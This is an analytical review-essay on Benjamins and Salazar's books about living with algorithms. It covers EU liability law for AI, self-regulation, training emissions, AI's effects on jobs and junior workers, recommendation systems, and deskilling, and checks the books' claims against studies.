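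### Who is responsible when AI causes harm

According to the paper, before AI, users were responsible for misusing a device and manufacturers for its failures. With a system that keeps learning, such as a driverless car, the authors think it is unclear who would be liable. That is hard to reconcile with the closing advice of *El algoritmo y yo* that readers are, for now, responsible for any recommendation they follow.

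Both can be true if the book means moral responsibility for a free choice, such as which film to watch. But it would be bad legal advice, and it doesn't help the people in the book's examples, because a patient whom an algorithm passes over for treatment hasn't followed any recommendation.

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) gives a clearer answer than Benjamins and Salazar had in 2020. It treats AI software as a product and its provider as a manufacturer. An injured person must show that a defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. According to the European Parliament's summary, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

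*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the directive covers defects that arise from what a machine learns after release, so a manufacturer can't simply blame the machine. It adds that a court will presume a defect if the manufacturer withholds technical evidence the court has ordered it to produce. According to the legal blog Product Law Perspective (2026), the manufacturer also can't use its terms and conditions to shift responsibility to users, because the directive doesn't let it limit its liability by contract.

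So for an injury in a driverless car, the position is now fairly good for the victim. For other harms it is worse:

- Discrimination, a breach of privacy or a purely financial loss doesn't trigger liability under the directive by itself. Someone who is unfairly refused a loan has to use other laws.
- Information isn't a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on an Austrian newspaper that had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours, when it should have said minutes. The court decided that the wrong advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. If a chatbot gave the same advice, a judge would have to decide whether this was bad information or defective software.
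- Proof will still be hard. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) expects disputes over what counts as a defect in complex systems that adapt.

Makers also have a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge available. This could appeal to the maker of a system whose workings nobody fully understands. Countries may disallow the defence for certain products, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Spain has denied it to makers of medicines since 1994, and a Spanish research foundation wants to end that exception, as Europa Press' *Fundación CEFI apuesta por implantar la exoneración de responsabilidad* (2026) reported on 30 November. Spanish lawmakers will also have to decide whether to allow the defence for AI.

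The directive covers only products that reach the market from 9 December 2026, and each country has to write it into national law by that day. In August Reed Smith found no public progress in Spain, and at the end of November Europa Press described the Spanish law as still to come. A separate directive on AI liability will not fill the gaps, because the Commission formally withdrew its proposal in October 2025. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) cites a study for the European Parliament that found both texts inadequate and recommended strict liability for high-risk AI.

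The paper also mentions the controversial idea of giving robots legal status. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) explains why the idea persists. An autonomous system may have no human operator and no identifiable manufacturer, so responsibility could become too diffuse to matter. But a robot with legal status and no money couldn't compensate anyone. The directive's approach of finding a company to pay is better when one can be found.

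The EU AI Act imposes duties before harm occurs. It requires human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those that help to choose job applicants or assess borrowers. The duties fall on the companies that supply these systems and the organisations that use them, not on people using AI privately. This is quite different from telling users that they are always responsible.

But most of these duties don't apply yet. The July 2026 amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as recruitment and lending, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Union said technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems already on the market by then will mostly be exempt unless their makers change the design significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

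### Self-regulation and "should I?"

Until such laws apply, a lot depends on what companies choose to do. The paper recommends codes of conduct and asks private companies to "be clear on how responsible they want to act and become". This wording is odd because it suggests that companies may choose how responsible to be. *El algoritmo y yo* likewise places companies on a spectrum from AI for social good to criminal use. It asks what a company should do when it discovers that its product spreads false news or causes addiction, and notes that no company has given an explicit answer.

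Benjamins's job at Telefónica gives a sceptic some grounds for suspicion here. The paper's rule on anonymous data suits a phone company, and its concerns about giants are directed at American and Chinese technology firms rather than telecommunications companies. But Benjamins and Salazar also welcome European data protection law, propose international oversight and devote a part of the second book to the Commission's AI proposal.

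Weapons are a good test of self-regulation, and the paper mentions the case. Google employees had written to their chief executive to question the company's work on defence projects. In 2018 Google published principles that ruled out AI for weapons, but in February 2025 it dropped that commitment. A company can withdraw a voluntary promise whenever its interests change. The AI Act doesn't help here because it excludes systems for purely military use. The first book has a chapter on war, but the second book's section on AI in warfare fits on a single page.

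Benjamins and Salazar worry about the concentration of power in Google, Amazon, Facebook, Apple, Microsoft, Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent, and attribute these companies' dominance mostly to the data they hold. Their list has dated more than their concern. It omits OpenAI and Anthropic, which became leading developers without a giant's store of customer data. But both needed enormous computing power, and they got much of it from Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Benjamins and Salazar's worry about public services that depend on a private "black box", such as police use of Amazon's face recognition, is therefore as relevant as it was.

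Benjamins and Salazar close by advising people who develop or introduce AI to ask "should I?" instead of saying "I can". In practice, this means deciding what problem needs solving before asking whether AI is the right tool. This is good advice for a hospital or a school, but it is weaker for a company racing its competitors, which may conclude that it shouldn't release a product and then watch a competitor do so. Asking the question also helps only if someone has the authority to answer no.

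### The five cars

The seven challenges leave out energy use, which comes up in the second book's chapter on travel. Benjamins and Salazar cite a 2019 study from the University of Massachusetts Amherst that they say found that one complex language algorithm uses as much energy as five cars over their lifetimes.

The study is *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* by Emma Strubell, Ananya Ganesh and Andrew McCallum. It compared carbon emissions, not energy. It estimated about 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide for the algorithm and 57 tonnes for an average American car, including its fuel, which does match the figure of five cars. But the 284 tonnes were for an automated search through thousands of possible designs for a language model. The study estimated that training one large model of the same type, without the search, produced less than 0.1 tonnes.

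Even the figure for the search was far too high. David Patterson and colleagues, most of them at Google, where the search had taken place, corrected it in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021). Google had tested the search's designs on a small model, but Strubell's team, who had no access to Google's records, had assumed a full-sized one. Google's hardware and data centres were also more efficient than average. The corrected figure was 3.2 tonnes, 88 times lower, or about a twentieth of one car's lifetime emissions.

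Benjamins and Salazar could hardly have known much about a correction that appeared in the year they were writing, but they could have avoided confusing a search with a single algorithm. Their general concern was still reasonable. Patterson's team estimated that training GPT-3 emitted 552 tonnes of CO2, almost as much as ten cars emit over their lifetimes, and that doesn't include the electricity used to answer users' questions. The book's call for developers to measure and publish the footprint of each algorithm was the right response, since the five-car figure was wrong because outsiders had to guess.

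## Jobs and daily life alongside algorithms

Near the end of *El algoritmo y yo*, Benjamins and Salazar tell readers that AI has not come to replace their professions. They call it a complement to work, as they do with relationships, provided that people guide the algorithms now, which most employees cannot do by themselves.

The academic paper behind the book is less reassuring. Benjamins and Salazar García ask whether AI might take over so many tasks that unemployment "will skyrocket". They also ask how the state would pay for pensions with fewer workers paying income tax and more people needing benefits. They raise a robot tax and a universal basic income as possible answers, but neither support nor oppose them.

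There is a case for a robot tax even without mass unemployment. Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020) that the effective tax rate in the United States was 25.5% to 33.5% on labour but only about 5% on equipment and software. Because of this gap, a company can save money by replacing a worker with a machine that does the job slightly worse. However, a robot is hard to define for tax purposes, especially when it is subscription software that many employees share.

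The best evidence on basic income is probably a trial that Eva Vivalt and colleagues described in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024). They gave 1,000 low-income Americans $1,000 a month for three years and compared them with 2,000 people who received $50 a month. The first group worked about 1.3 hours less a week than the second. But the money supplemented wages, so we can't learn much from the trial about a society in which most people have none.

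The first book's chapter on jobs, "Fired by a robot", has a section headed "fewer ghosts and more facts", and its guests include Jacques Bughin of the McKinsey Global Institute. Salazar set out her own position in an earlier book about robots. Fundación Pablo VI's *La revolución de los robots* quotes her as expecting machines to replace some mechanical work and low-impact decisions, while new tasks appear around the machines' data, as in past industrial revolutions. She thinks people and machines should continue to share complex decisions in health or law. She also thinks the transition could be a "gentle stroll" rather than a social divide if someone explains these changes clearly to citizens.

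She is right about new tasks. David Autor and colleagues found in *New Frontiers* (2024) that about 60% of American workers in 2018 had job titles that didn't exist in 1940. Her description of the change as a gentle stroll is harder to accept. Robert Allen showed in *Engels' Pause* (2009) that British wages stagnated for much of the early nineteenth century while output per worker grew; explaining the power loom more clearly to hand weavers wouldn't have raised their pay.

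### Robot reporters

Benjamins and Salazar's most detailed example of AI as a colleague is journalism. In their first book, they write that the Associated Press used a program to produce 3,700 more stories a year, almost four times as many as before. In the second, they add that automation gave the staff 20% more time, which they used for longer and deeper reports.

Both figures come from the AP, but Benjamins and Salazar misreport them. In 2014 the agency began to automate its short reports on American companies' quarterly earnings. Its reporters had been writing about 300 of these a quarter. Lisa Gibbs, then the AP's business editor, later said that the total had risen twelvefold, to over 3,700 a quarter. That is nearly 15,000 a year, so Benjamins and Salazar greatly understate the increase. They overstate the time saved, since the AP's 20% referred to the time reporters spent covering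 earnings, not to the whole staff's working hours.

The program followed rules rather than learning from data. It took a company's results from a financial database and put them into sentences that people had written in advance, choosing the wording according to, say, whether profits beat analysts' forecasts.

Here AI did complement human work, because nobody would have written most of the extra stories without it. The stories also had some value. Elizabeth Blankespoor, Ed deHaan and Christina Zhu found in *Capital market effects of media synthesis and dissemination* (2018) that trading in companies' shares increased once the AP's automated coverage began.

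*The Washington Post*'s program, Heliograf, filled a similar gap. Digiday reported in *The Washington Post's robot reporter has published 850 articles in the past year* (2017) that about 500 of the 850 articles covered the 2016 elections and drew more than 500,000 clicks. That is around a thousand each, too few to justify sending a reporter.

So neither program shows what happens when AI can do the work reporters already do or take away their readers. In February 2026 the *Post* laid off about a third of its staff. Its executive editor, Matt Murray, told employees that search traffic had fallen by nearly half in three years and that AI-generated content was changing what readers expected. The paper also had heavy losses and cancelled subscriptions, so AI can't be blamed for all of the layoffs. Still, Benjamins and Salazar's discussion of robot reporters is about who writes the news, while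 part of the *Post*'s problem was that people could get the news without visiting the paper.

Alfredo Urdaci, a journalist who contributed to the second book, jokes that readers can tell he wrote his piece himself because it contains mistakes and imprecise data. This test no longer works, since chatbots also make mistakes, such as inventing references.

### Who has lost work

The strongest evidence of harm concerns people starting their careers. La Nación's *Sin juniors no habrá empresas* reports that a Stanford study found a substantial fall in early-career employment in fields such as software and customer service. In that study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used the records of ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. From late 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13%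 relative to less exposed ones. Older workers in the same occupations didn't see this fall. The researchers compared workers within the same company, so a firm that was shrinking overall wouldn't produce the gap. The study is observational. Technology companies had overhired during the pandemic, but the pattern remained when the researchers excluded them.

Other studies found smaller effects. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records. They found no effect on pay or hours and could rule out average effects larger than 1%, but their data end in 2024, before AI agents were in wide use. According to PwC's *Barómetro Global de la IA en el Empleo 2026* (2026), the number of entry-level roles in highly exposed jobs has held steady worldwide, but entry-level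 positions that now require more senior skills have grown by 35%.

The Spanish evidence is thinner. El Plural's *Javier Cañizares, CEO de Hirint* (2026) mentions a 5% fall in job offers in computing and telecommunications, but these are advertisements, not jobs, and companies may cut them for many reasons. Spain's unemployment rate fell from about 16% in late 2020 to below 10% at the end of 2025. The mass unemployment discussed in the authors' paper hasn't happened, but a national rate can hide trouble among young programmers.

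The economist Cabrales (2026), in *El impacto de la IA generativa en el trabajo y la educación*, concludes that AI is reorganising tasks more than eliminating jobs, but that it favours senior workers and may keep junior workers out. He also points out that automation can raise or lower the expertise a job requires, which affects pay. Satellite navigation, for example, removed the hardest part of driving a taxi, knowing the streets. More people could then do the job, so the number of drivers grew and their pay came under pressure. If a program instead takes over an accountant's easiest tasks, the remaining work requires more expertise, so pay may rise but fewer people will qualify.

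Daza-Ramirez (2026) adds in *Automatizar la parte equivocada de un puesto sale caro* that automating a task can deprive junior staff of training. This is a problem for Benjamins and Salazar's idea of a complement. A short earnings report is tedious for an experienced financial journalist but good practice for a new one. AI can therefore complement everyone now employed in a profession and still keep newcomers from entering it.

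The workforce data firm Revelio Labs (2026) reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* that worldwide call centre employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The fall began in rich countries and coincided with the rise of AI chatbots, which suggests but doesn't prove that chatbots caused it. In the middle-income countries the firm studied, half of the workers who left their call centre jobs found other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

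US employers blamed AI for 208,000 layoffs from May 2023 to October 2026, according to a Goldman Sachs count reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month, out of roughly 1.7 million total layoffs and dismissals. The count could be too high, because chief executives would rather tell investors that layoffs are due to AI than to weak sales, or too low, because it leaves out people whom companies never hired because of AI.

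Employers can also be wrong about what AI has replaced. The Swedish payments company Klarna announced in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. A year later its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, admitted that cutting costs had lowered quality, and the company began recruiting people again.

### Training a recommendation algorithm

Outside work, most readers of *El algoritmo y yo* would have met AI as a list of suggested films or products. The authors open the book with advice on "improving" and "educating" the algorithm behind such a list, and they divide these algorithms by what they use:

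- **Content.** The program suggests items similar to those a person liked. Users can watch plenty of films they enjoy when they first join and, where the service allows it, label films themselves.
- **A profile.** The program uses what it knows about the person. Users can complete their profile by hand and rate the suggestions they receive.
- **Other people's choices.** The program suggests what people who watched or bought the same things went on to choose. This is called collaborative filtering, and the authors think users can do little about it.

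They are too pessimistic about collaborative filtering. Users can't change what other people chose, but their own record determines which other people count as similar to them. Suppose that Ana's son watches a horror film on her account and the service treats it as a film she loved. The ratings here are invented:

| | Western | Horror film | Musical |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana, with her son's film | 5 | 5 | ? |
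| Ana, after correcting the rating | 5 | 1 | ? |
| Luis | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Marta | 1 | 5 | 1 |

A simple program could predict Ana's rating for the musical by averaging Luis's and Marta's, giving more weight to the person whose other ratings are closer to hers. Each person's weight is 1/(1 + *d*), where *d* is the total difference between their ratings of the western and the horror film and Ana's. At first Ana is 4 points away from both Luis and Marta, so they count equally and the prediction is 3. After the correction she is 0 points from Luis and 8 from Marta, so the weights become 1 and 1/9 and the prediction rises to 4.6.

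Real services mix all these methods and add signals such as how long someone watches, so one correction matters much less. Studies of YouTube disagree about how much control users have. Becca Ricks and Jesse McCrosky of Mozilla, in *Does This Button Work?* (2022), used data from more than 22,000 volunteers and found that the "Not interested" button prevented only 11% of unwanted recommendations, and "Don't recommend channel" 43%. But in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2024), Alexander Liu, Siqi Wu and Paul Resnick found that "Not interested" removed 88% of unwanted recommendations from the home page. They used simulated viewers who watched videos on one topic and then pressed the button repeatedly. Real people have messier histories and few are so persistent, so Mozilla's figure is probably nearer to ordinary experience. Liu's team also surveyed 300 users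 and found that 44% didn't know the button existed, which is reason enough for advice like Benjamins and Salazar's.

Benjamins and Salazar write that, in theory, the more data people share, the better the algorithm will serve them, although they tell readers to share only what they are comfortable with. This confuses predicting what people will do with serving them well. Smitha Milli and colleagues tested Twitter's ranking in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025). The ranking showed people more political posts that were angry and hostile than a chronological feed did, and users did not prefer the political posts it selected. The algorithm had learned what they would react to. As Benjamins and Salazar point out, the provider owns the algorithm, and the provider also decides what it should maximise. Users cannot change that goal by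 supplying more data, such as film ratings.

In 2021 Benjamins and Salazar could point readers to only weak legal protection against this. Their chapter on shopping reprints parts of Spain's Charter of Digital Rights, including a right not to be located and profiled, but the charter isn't binding. The European Union's Digital Services Act is binding, and since August 2023 it has required platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU to offer a version of each recommendation system that doesn't rely on profiling. Companies can still make that option inconvenient. In October 2025 a court in Amsterdam ordered Meta to let Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram keep their choice of feed, because the apps kept returning them to the profiled one.

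Switching off profiling doesn't guarantee a better feed. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Andrew Guess and colleagues gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months. These users spent less time on the platforms but saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, and their political attitudes hardly changed. Switching off profiling may also fail to undo its earlier effects. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Germain Gauthier and colleagues report an experiment with about 5,000 X users. Switching the algorithm on moved users' opinions to the right, but switching it off didn't move them back, apparently because users kept following accounts the algorithm had led them to.

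### Gyms for the mind

The authors end the book's advice with seven recommendations:

1. Decide what needs solving, and whether there are enough data, before turning to AI.
2. Combine traditional knowledge with creativity, critical thinking, communication and collaboration in education, and keep learning at any age.
3. Practise making decisions.
4. Learn enough to judge an algorithm's recommendation, and treat it as an option.
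5. See AI as a complement to relationships and professions.
6. Ask "should I?" instead of saying "I can".
7. Be "humanly happy, not artificially perfect".

Part of the first is out of date, because in 2021 an organisation usually needed its own data to build an AI system, whereas now anyone can ask a general model a question. The advice on judging recommendations matters more now, but it depends on the advice to practise, because people can't judge an answer in a subject they have forgotten or never learned.

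Benjamins and Salazar supported their warning about weaker minds with comparisons to muscles and telephone numbers, but there is now better evidence. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, compared colonoscopies at four Polish centres before and after they introduced AI that highlights possible growths on the screen. The study included 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the AI arrived and 648 that doctors did without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

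This result is worrying because the 19 doctors were experienced. But the study wasn't randomised, so the patients examined without AI in the later period may have been different, and the centres had also become busier. Three months also seems a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations. Saeed Soleymanjahi and colleagues (2024) pooled 44 randomised trials and found that doctors using AI detected adenomas in 44.7% of patients, compared with 36.7% for doctors without it. A hospital that gave up AI to protect its doctors' skills would therefore miss more growths.

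*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, reports an experiment with nearly a thousand Turkish secondary school students. Those who used an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on mathematics practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse in a later exam taken without it. A second group used a version that gave hints prepared by teachers instead of answers. They did 127% better in practice, with no significant loss in the exam. In the education chapter of *El algoritmo y yo*, Benjamins and Salazar expect personalised AI teaching to improve learning considerably. The Turkish results support this only for software that gives students hints and leaves them to work out the answers.

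Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin found something similar among adults in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). They asked 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant weren't significantly faster, and they scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one. Those who asked the assistant to explain things did better than those who had it write the code.

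Benjamins and Salazar's recommendation to practise is sound, but changing how people use AI may be more useful than a separate "gym". For instance, a student can attempt a problem before looking at the answer. Not every skill is worth preserving, either. Forgetting telephone numbers does little harm, but a doctor needs to notice when the system is wrong.

Commercial pilots already have something like a gym for the mind, because airlines have to send them back to the simulator regularly, in working time. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), by Stephen Casner and colleagues, describes a simulator test of 16 airline pilots. They could still handle the controls well, but without the automation many struggled to keep track of their position or recognise a failed instrument. A junior employee whose manager expects twice as many reports because of AI has no protected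 time for practice, and can't follow Benjamins and Salazar's advice without falling behind.

### Agreeing among humans

Salazar's organisation, OdiseIA, launched the OdiseIA4Human movement in October 2026. The movement targets companies, schools and public authorities as well as individuals, so it could in principle reach the people who set that employee's targets. OdiseIA calls its central idea "human–human alignment". In AI research, alignment usually means getting a system to pursue the goals that people intend. OdiseIA wants people to agree first on which values to protect, what limits to set and what future to build. It argues that a real alliance between humans and AI is possible only after they do.

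"Human values" is indeed a vague target when humans disagree, but OdiseIA offers no procedure for reaching agreement and doesn't explain who should decide if people can't agree. Some disputes about AI also have little to do with values. A company that saves money by hiring no juniors and a graduate who needs a first job may understand each other and still want different things. They need a law, a union or a subsidy more than a shared vision. Engineers also shouldn't wait for humanity to agree before working to make systems do what their users ask.

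The movement's planned activities are mostly for study and persuasion. Besides the summit and the report on AI and work, which will also look ahead to 2035, the movement plans an open international community and a competition. The competition will invite people to invent professions that combine human abilities with AI, and it absorbs existing awards from Salazar's university and the consultancy Deloitte. The report could be the most valuable of these activities if it follows what happens to junior workers, since Spain has so little evidence about them.

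OdiseIA also says that using AI "is no longer an option". In 2021 Salazar and Benjamins still advised people to consider doing without it. That advice was better for a teacher or a patient who wants to refuse it.
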